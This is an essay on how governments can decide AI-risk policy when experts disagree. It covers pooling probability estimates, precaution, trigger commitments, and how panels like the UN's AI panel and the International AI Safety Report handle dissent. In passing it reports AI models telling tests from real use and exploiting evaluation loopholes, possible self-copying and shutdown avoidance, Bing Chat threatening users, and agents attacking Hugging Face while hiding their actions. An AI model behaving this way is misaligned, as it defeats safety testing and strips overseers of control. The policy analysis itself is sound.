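Suppose the rule costs 1 unit and halves the risk, and the minister counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. The rule is then worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. With the arithmetic mean, the rule prevents an expected loss of about 5 units, well above its cost, so the minister should adopt it. With the geometric mean, it prevents about 0.85 units, so the minister should reject it. The decision therefore depends on the pooling method, even though the advisers'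 estimates and the rule are the same.

Giving the advisers unequal weight doesn't remove the problem. For the rule to pass, the concerned adviser needs only 9.5% of the weight under arithmetic pooling, but about 53% under geometric pooling.

Disagreement about p matters less if the stakes are very high or fairly low. If L is below 10, even the concerned adviser should reject the rule, and if it is above about 1,670, even the sceptic should accept it. The pooling method makes a difference only when L is between roughly 20 and 117. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That sceptic's threshold for action was evidently below 1%, so the difference between the two estimates had no practical importance.

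A risk-assessment researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter would set the decision thresholds first, because a probability of doom matters only in relation to a particular decision. A minister who followed this advice might find that she didn't need to combine the experts' estimates.

The formula also helps separate facts from values. The probability p and the effect r are factual questions, though r also depends on how rivals would react. The cost c is partly factual, because economists can estimate lost sales, but somebody has to decide how lost sales compare with a delay in finding a new medicine. L is mostly a value judgement, because no measurement can show how much worse extinction is than a recession, or whether the loss includes people who would never be born. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into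 definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The formula contains all four types, including the definitional question of what counts as a catastrophe.

The pooling method reflects a judgement about the advisers, such as whether they drew on separate evidence. If the minister chose the method after seeing the estimates, she could pick the one that gave the answer she wanted, so she should announce it before she asks for them.

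### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on any of the conflicting estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, and that a probability does not count as one unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it. They consider several ways to derive such a probability and think none of them works for AI.

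An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by only 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI risk, however, depends on technological progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a theory of either that is nearly as good as physics.

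Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In FRI's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is weak evidence that her estimates of rare dangers can be trusted. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%, so she exaggerates rare dangers, sometimes enormously. They calculate that detecting the exaggeration would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. This is their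 strongest argument, and it shows that a large exaggeration could go unnoticed, though not that anyone has exaggerated.

They also give reasons to suspect exaggeration. One is the self-selection of AI researchers, and another is that a high estimate can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. The logarithmic scoring rule, a common way of grading forecasts, also gives an infinite penalty for forecasting 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to err on the high side. This last reason is weak for extinction, since nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

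Finally, they warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. If L is large enough, c/(rL) is close to zero, and almost any restriction seems worthwhile, however weak the evidence for p. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates.

Critics reply that refusing to state a number still implies one. If the minister accepts the values of c, r and L in the example and rejects the rule, she is acting as if the risk were below 2%. The reply is correct, but it gives only a range, not an estimate, and she might have rejected the rule because she doubted that it would halve the risk.

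When experts' estimates conflict, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people accept that principle, but it is not based on evidence about AI. Under it, releasing a model also counts as the neutral choice, even though a company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

A reader who commented on the essay found a more damaging inconsistency. The essay claims that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what increases it. Another reader raised a problem with both sides' estimates, which usually include some guess about how companies and governments will respond. A government deciding whether to build an asteroid defence needs to know the risk without one. Similarly, if the sceptic's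 0.12% already assumes sensible regulation, the minister can't use it as a reason not to regulate. She should ask both advisers what the risk would be without the rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should treat 20% or 0.12% as a measurement, but a government can still use the numbers to find out which policies depend on them. It also has several ways to choose a policy without settling on one number.

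### Precaution

Taking a precautionary approach means guarding against a severe harm before the danger is proven. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several AI companies did this in 2025 when they released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies didn't have to agree on a probability of harm, and they could still sell their products.

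Precaution is harder to apply when the measure is expensive. Tests can almost never rule out a danger completely, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion even though nobody can rule it out. Somebody therefore has to decide which possibilities are serious enough to act on, and that again requires estimating probabilities. A precaution can also be dangerous, as a pause would be if it let a less careful rival take the lead. Precaution works best for measures like the companies' safeguards, which cost little and are unlikely to make things worse.

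### Choosing what every adviser could accept

The minister could also look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever adviser is right, which decision theorists call a robust choice. Suppose she has a third option, a light measure that costs 0.02 units and cuts the risk by a fifth. The table gives each policy's expected loss, which is its cost plus 100 times the remaining risk.

| Policy | Loss if the risk is 20% | Loss if the risk is 0.12% |
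|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 | 0.12 |
| Light measure | 16.02 | 0.116 |
| Costly rule | 11 | 1.06 |

Both advisers think the light measure is better than no action, so the minister can adopt it without deciding between them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend roughly this kind of policy, which is compatible with a range of estimates and helps even if the risk is negligible. Better cybersecurity and screening of synthetic DNA orders are examples, because they also stop attackers who don't use AI.

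But a policy that both advisers prefer to doing nothing may still be far from enough. If the concerned adviser is right, the light measure leaves an expected loss of 16 units, compared with 11 under the costly rule. Another common test is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available one. The light measure could turn out about 5 units worse than the best choice, and the costly rule less than 1. By this test the minister should choose the costly rule, so two reasonable definitions of robustness lead to opposite choices.

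The result also depends on which advisers the minister includes, so she still has to choose them even if she avoids choosing between their views. If she adds one who puts the risk at exactly zero, even the light measure fails unless it has other benefits. If she adds Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, the regret from doing too little becomes much larger.

### Paying for information first

A minister who can't tell which adviser is right might pay to find out before she acts. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely to be right and is considering only the costly rule. If she imposes it now, her expected loss is 6.03 units. If she could first learn who was right, she would impose the rule only if the concerned adviser was, and her expected loss would fall to 5.56 units. The information would be worth 0.47 units, almost half the cost of the rule.

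No study could settle the disagreement, since even the best question from FRI's project was likely to close only about 5% of the gap between the concerned and the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how a fairly informative question might change people's estimates of the risk. A concerned person who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on the answer. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% or 0.41%.

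With a threshold of 2%, the concerned person would want the rule whatever the research found, so the research is worth nothing to her for this decision. The sceptic opposes the rule today but would support it at 3.37%. He gives that result a 20% chance, and the rule's benefit would then exceed its cost by 0.685 units, so the research is worth up to about 0.14 units to him. This helps explain why sceptics often ask for more research while worried people complain about delay, even if both are sincere.

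Better forecasting questions would help. For *Conditional Trees*, FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find out what would change their minds about AI risk. The resulting questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times more informative about extinction than popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, this comparison relies on estimates from only eight superforecasters, and the popular questions were so uninformative that the new ones may still not be very informative.

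For AI, the obvious measure is to require companies to test models before release and report incidents, but the companies then produce much of the evidence about themselves. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence US regulators receive through public comments, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A minister could therefore receive a great deal of information but learn mainly what the companies wanted her to know.

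### Commitments with a trigger

The minister could make an if-then commitment, announcing that the rule will take effect if a test finds a specified dangerous ability. The sceptic at 1% could accept this if a positive result would raise his estimate to 3.37%, since he would then want the rule anyway. The concerned person would prefer to have the rule at once, but she might accept the commitment as the best she can get. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can thus agree in advance on what to do if it does.

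AI companies already make commitments of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few governments have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

Much depends on who sets the trigger. A company that writes its own can set it just above its next model's capabilities, choose an easy test, or drop the promise later, as Anthropic did with its promise to halt development. Safety researchers might set the trigger so low that it amounted to an immediate ban. Technical expertise alone can't settle the choice because it involves inductive risk, which means judging whether it would be worse to act needlessly or to act too late.

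A well-chosen trigger can still fail if the test for it is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. The trigger might also come too late, since a model that can already copy itself and avoid shutdown may be hard to regulate. A sensible commitment would respond to an earlier warning sign, but sceptics are less likely to accept earlier signs as evidence.

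### Acting early or waiting for evidence

All these methods face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, similarly warns that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. That warning covers only the risk of waiting, but acting too early is also risky, since companies and officials get used to a bad rule and legislators seldom find time to repeal it.

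Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They argued that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators did not understand the risks. At the time, California was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that many advocates of evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic, and that their demand implied that governments should not act on such risks until more was known.

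Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of evidence favours delay because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones. A system may also work well until it suddenly fails, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers that an opponent could use in court, so some evidence will never exist unless the law requires it.

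Casper and colleagues also point out that other industries used the tobacco companies' tactic to delay action on acid rain and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to believe that demanding scientific proof was always "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 statement did not disclose that five of its 17 signatories had ties to businesses, including Meta, that AI regulation might affect. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

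The minister trusts her advisers equally, so she is 50% sure that the risk is above the 2% threshold. If the law required her to be 95% sure, she could not impose the rule, even though the arithmetic mean suggests that it would save five times what it costs. Such a high standard would in effect let one sceptical adviser block any expensive measure. But if she acted whenever any adviser was worried, one pessimist could force her to adopt every rule he proposed.

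Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers work, and are more like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

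The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies. In *Science* in 2025, the group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

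Neither Bommasani's 2024 statement nor the work of Casper and colleagues settles what a government should do about a ban, a licence or a cap on computing power. The statement does not say what counts as a high standard of evidence, and Casper and colleagues do not say when process rules will have produced enough evidence to justify a substantive rule.

Process rules also cost more than their supporters tend to admit. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible for a company that spends billions on computing. An independent risk assessment is more expensive, and the cost would burden a small developer more than OpenAI. Critics also fear that paperwork requirements will gradually lead to prohibitions. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, and that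 a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good reply if officials weigh the information fairly, but they could adopt stricter rules because of a single alarming incident report, even if the incident was atypical.

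## How do expert bodies handle disagreement?

If governments adopt the process rules that Casper and colleagues want, companies will send them many incident reports and risk assessments that someone will have to interpret. Governments usually give such work to a committee of experts, which has to reach a decision or write a report even when its members disagree. Central bankers and climate scientists have had decades to work out how to do this.

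### Central bankers vote

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee set the UK's main interest rate. In August 2025 four of them wanted to keep it at 4.25%, four wanted 4% and one wanted 3.75%. No option had a majority, so for the first time in its history the committee voted again, and the ninth member settled for 4%. The members still disagreed about the economy, but their voting rule produced a decision, and the Bank published the five-to-four result with the members' names.

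The rule works partly because the government has already chosen the goal, inflation of 2% a year, so members argue mainly about how to reach it. Inflation figures come out every month, and after two or three years outsiders have some idea whether the majority or the dissenters understood the economy better. The Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, appoints the four outside members for three-year terms and need not reappoint them. The committee meets eight times a year, so it can also correct its mistakes.

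A committee with the power to license AI models would start without an agreed goal, so members' votes would partly express their own views about how much risk is acceptable. The committee would get useful feedback on narrow matters, such as whether a model it had approved later helped criminals break into computers, but none on extinction. A legislature could easily give the committee's members fixed terms of office.

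The committee could correct some mistakes but not others. It could reconsider a refusal at its next meeting, but if it let a company publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people all over the world could keep copies. The law might therefore require a larger majority for irreversible decisions, though this would give a minority of the experts a veto.

### Climate scientists grade their confidence

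The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments and does not make policy. Its authors rate their confidence in each main finding from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how well studies agree. Where the evidence allows, they also state a probability in standard terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line and must all accept the wording.

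Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries when the UN negotiated its AI panel. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel's science loses credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore it if they take no part. The IPCC lets governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence and conclusions. A government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it later. But each cycle of IPCC reports takes six or seven years, and Oweke says that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

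An AI panel could adopt the confidence scale immediately. It would have to put low confidence on any probability of extinction, because the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. It could put much higher confidence on the finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Low confidence in an estimate of 10% would mean that the true figure could be far lower or far higher, but some readers would take it to mean that the risk is low.

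The rest of the IPCC's method would be harder to copy. Climate scientists share a well-tested physical theory and can compare old projections with measured temperatures. AI researchers have no such theory of an AI catastrophe and no comparable measurements to check their forecasts against. AI also changes too fast for a six-year reporting cycle. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, so if the trend held, systems could complete tasks about a thousand times as long by the next report.

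Line-by-line approval would also let governments bargain over findings about their own companies. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Either government could delay approval of a sentence it disliked.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. If a reviewer and a writer disagree, the writing team decides, without a vote or government approval. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback only, and civil society groups, companies and a group of senior researchers also comment on the draft. Bengio and colleagues explain that the writers use this feedback "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content,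 while Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility.

This is fast and protects the text from governments, but it gives one scientist with well-known views a great deal of influence. A wide range of contributors partly makes up for that. Kapoor is in the writing group for the 2026 edition, and the senior advisers include Hinton and Russell as well as Narayanan and Dietterich, who both refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even of Bengio, so a reader can't infer from Narayanan's name that he agrees with the section on loss of control.

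The report deals with much of the disagreement by describing a range. The 2024 interim edition said that experts disagreed about how plausible a loss of control was. The 2026 edition, drawing on OECD scenarios and FRI forecasts, says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This list is accurate and hard to object to, but a minister can't learn from it alone whether experts are evenly divided among the three futures or nearly all expect the same one.

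The choice of topics can also settle a disagreement before anyone starts writing. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly because other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the broader concerns. The report therefore gives less space to experts who think present harms matter most, although nobody has refuted their view.

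### Who chose the UN panel, and who can overrule it?

The UN panel has 40 members and a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Oweke calls the resolution vague and says governments could not agree on detailed rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides matters such as conflicts of interest and how experts make decisions. But the UN panel has to devise its own working methods, as Secretary-General António Guterres told its members in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

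The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reports that Guterres chose the members he proposed from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed the applications, and that members serve for three years. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate complained that the selection was not transparent and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

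During the negotiations over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory role and more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel, and they largely won. According to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments therefore cannot remove any of the findings, but they have not endorsed them either. This matters most for the United States, which voted against the panel and is home to most of the companies the panel writes about.

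The UN may have more influence than governments intended. Oweke says governments did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. According to the press release, the office and its head coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies, but do not direct the scientific work.

### Did the UN panel hide its disagreements?

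The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. Bengio, one of its two chairs, described the process to the General Assembly. Members chose among seven working groups, on subjects such as economics, security and human rights, and could attend any group's meetings. Volunteers from each group formed an editorial team to make urgent decisions. The other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of "moments of hair-tearing frustration" but said that scientists from rival countries had agreed on most issues with remarkable ease.

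The transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), also records her warning that "consensus has a cost". She said that a group of 40 works towards the middle ground, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She told governments to regard the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At a United Nations press briefing on 1 July, she called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on.

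The report itself claims only to represent "a broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". If some members reject some points, the report can't be the minimum that all of them accept. Suppose 30 of the 40 members accept a certain warning. A panel that required unanimity would leave it out, but one that required only broad consensus might include it. The other ten would then think the report too alarming on that point.

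A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected to this approach. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but instead presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They say that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that such a panel is valuable because it can show governments where and why. They slightly misquote the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", whereas the original leaves open that some members do. Virginia Dignum is hardly hostile to the project, since she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

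The charge is only partly fair, because the report does set out conflicting evidence in places. On jobs, for example, it cites an American finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% in relative terms, alongside Danish data that show almost no effect. It suggests that different institutions may explain the difference. But the report doesn't show how the 40 members divided over the main warnings.

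Some evidence suggests that the members did divide. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly, attributes an account of the panel's discussions to Bengio. By this account, most members worried far more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about more hypothetical dangers. Both industry-linked members and ordinary academics resisted the hypothetical dangers, and the report was going to mention deception by AI systems but not a possible loss of control. The account is second-hand and dates from May. The published report does mention loss of control and warns that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, so either the panel's discussions progressed after May or the account was incomplete.

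Tucker and colleagues complain of the opposite bias. They think the report gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk and the most advanced models, and too little to the harm existing systems do to ordinary people. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. One side apparently feared that colleagues would keep loss of control out of the report, while the other thinks it got too much space. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether it reflects the members' balanced judgement, the preferences of the most determined ones or a hurried compromise, so the critics have a good case for more openness even if they are wrong about the priorities.

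They also object to some of the evidence. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but relies on benchmark scores and trends that come from developers or people close to them. The panel may have had little choice, because outsiders can't measure what companies don't disclose, but it could still have marked which findings depended on such sources.

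### Facts for the scientists, policy for the governments

At the press briefing, an AFP reporter asked whether a panel that makes no recommendations was repeating the early history of the IPCC, which described climate change for decades while governments did little. Bengio answered that when people mix truth with preferences, "the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. Governments can argue about policy in the Global Dialogue, and scientists who want particular laws can campaign for them outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. Ressa added that the report can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

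The separation probably made agreement easier, as it did for the research priorities scientists agreed on in Singapore. But it can't remove value judgements from the report. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) points out that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. In his view, the UN takes for granted that poorer countries should adopt AI quickly. A member who questioned that would be disagreeing about aims, and a report that records only scientific disagreements would omit her view.

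The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published again on 21 September, with a short thematic brief on a single event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Oweke says that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the panel released this one unedited. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, according to the panel's web page presenting it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

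The brief does report that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss such scenarios as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The press release likewise gives two readings of the attack. The first, which is close to LeCun's, is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The second, which the panel calls "more insidious and grave", is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

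Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the brief only appears neutral about extinction, because the passage still serves to justify concern about AI models. They would treat the attack as ordinary corporate negligence and make the company liable, which doesn't require taking a side on contested catastrophes. They also object to describing agents as if they had motives, as in the suggestion that some "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group.

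The critics' liability argument is sound but incomplete. A court can punish a careless company without deciding whether AI will end humanity, but governments also want to know whether better sandboxes would be enough for the next, more capable agents, and a judgment against OpenAI wouldn't answer that question. The critics' position is also a little awkward, because they asked the panel in July to make disagreement visible and then criticised it in October for describing a disagreement. They could reply that they had asked for each side's reasons, which take more than a sentence to explain.

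The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans more briefs, and its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Bengio has said that the panel may also set up a way to consult outside experts. That would bring in more views, and some should come from new people because the panel overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio leads both, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. A government therefore learns less when the two bodies agree than it would from agreement between two independent groups.

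### Experts who can raise a formal alarm

The European Union's AI Act gives a panel of scientists slightly more power than either of these bodies has. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects the members, who must each be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of interests. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining why.

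The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The scientists can officially raise a danger, but they can't order a shutdown, and the Commission can in effect overrule them by not acting.

Disagreement about probabilities is less of a problem here than in a report on AI risk as a whole. If one expert sees a 20% chance that a model could help someone attack a power grid and another sees a 2% chance, both might still find reason to suspect a risk. Neither needs much certainty, because a false alarm would mainly create some work for the company and the officials. The law's wording also excludes the hardest dispute, because a general fear that AI will one day escape human control is not a concrete risk from an identifiable model.

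The absence of an alert is harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether all the panel's members think a model is safe or nearly half of them wanted to send an alert and were outvoted. Publishing the result of every vote would remove this ambiguity, although a company might be angry to learn that 20 scientists had voted to report its model when the Commission never investigated it.

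### Auditors who disagree

Auditors should find their disagreements easier to resolve because they answer narrower questions, but much depends on who hires them. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It does not require them to choose evaluators whom anyone else trusts. The White House accord is voluntary, so if a company's internal auditor approved a model that the external auditor rejected, the accord would not legally require the company to listen to the external auditor.

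A company that may choose its auditor can also profit from disagreement. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each honest auditor has an 80% chance of finding it. The company hires three, who work independently, and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that at least one of them misses the fault is

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

A safeguard that should fail one time in five now fails almost half the time, even though no one has lied. If the law made the company publish all three reports, the public would remain unaware of the fault only if all three auditors missed it, a chance of 0.2³, or 0.8%. In practice, auditors who use the same tests would often miss the same faults, so the improvement would be smaller, but the publication rule would still matter more than any single auditor's skill.

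A government could instead assign the auditors itself. This would stop companies from shopping around for auditors, but officials would need a list of approved ones, the kind of closed list that Ghosh warned against. A regulator also needs a rule for split results. If a failing result from one of three auditors blocked a release, careful auditors would sometimes stop a safe model by mistake. If a majority decided, a fault that only the best auditor could find would get through.

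### Holding experts to account, and the price

The Oslo scholars Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander start from the view that modern democracies can't do without experts. Laypeople can't easily check an expert's reasoning, so Holst and Molander ask which institutions could make it more likely that the people in charge really are experts and use their knowledge properly. Most of the proposals for the AI bodies are institutional safeguards of this kind, and each has a drawback.

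Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, including how much agreement counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. A published threshold would show whether a "broad" consensus means 21 members or 39, and would stop the chairs from changing the standard to suit a finding. The only drawback is that members might spend their few meetings arguing about procedure, which is a real risk for a panel that wrote its first report in about a month and a half.

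Publishing minority opinions would have greater drawbacks. A company that opposed a warning could quote the one member out of 40 who disagreed with it, much as tobacco companies exploited doubts about smoking. Some members might also be afraid to dissent in public, for example if they worked for an AI company or their government punished critics. The panel could let them dissent anonymously, but then nobody could check whether they had a financial interest or had been right before. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of members on each side with the strongest reasons for each view, and let individuals sign if they wished. Few readers would give a lone dissent too much weight if they saw that the vote was 39 to 1, and a government that saw a vote of 22 to 18 would learn that the panel was closely divided, which the July report did not show.

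Tucker and colleagues also ask for summaries of meetings and records of deliberation. These would help outsiders see whether an argument or a deadline had settled a dispute. But scientists who know their words will become public may defend their first opinion instead of admitting a mistake. Central banks face the same difficulty. The US Federal Reserve publishes its interest-rate committee's votes at once but waits about five years to release full transcripts. AI changes so quickly that a five-year-old transcript would be mostly of historical interest, so the UN panel would need a much shorter delay, which would give its members less protection.

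Declarations of interest are standard in other fields. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The UN panel's July report contained no declarations. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and they recommend the European agency's method. That method would reduce members' privacy and might put off a few good candidates. Declarations also leave out what an expert already believed when she joined, which may influence her more than who pays her.

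Disclosure does not stop a member with a conflict of interest from taking part, so the critics also want rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. If they had to leave whenever the panel discussed the most advanced models, the panel would lose some of the people most likely to know how companies build them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which the main committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. The independent members would control the conclusions but still depend on the industry experts for some facts.

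Funding raises a similar problem. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry, and its July report doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. Some donors might then give less, which the panel can hardly afford, since Bengio used part of his General Assembly speech to ask for help paying for in-person meetings.

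None of these measures would regularly test the experts' judgement, as the monthly inflation figures do for central bankers. A panel could create a similar test by asking each member for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether AI agents will break into another company's systems, and publishing the scores. This would require few resources and would show governments which members forecast near-term events well. But given what FRI found when it compared short-term accuracy with estimates of long-term risk, the scores would barely help governments decide whom to believe about extinction.

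## Would citizens or elected politicians decide better?

Even a well-run expert panel may give a government divided advice. The usual alternatives are citizens and elected politicians. To justify replacing the experts, they would need to decide better or have a stronger claim to decide. Citizens can decide by voting, or they can advise through a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen at random and hear evidence before deliberating.

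### When a crowd beats a panel

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the best-known case that citizens would decide better. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and inclusive group tends to make better decisions than a few very able people because it has more cognitive diversity, meaning that its members see problems and look for solutions in different ways. One of her examples is the jury in the film *12 Angry Men*. A juror who grew up in a slum casts doubt on the prosecution's account of the stabbing because he knows how people hold a switchblade, a detail that a jury of brilliant lawyers might have missed.

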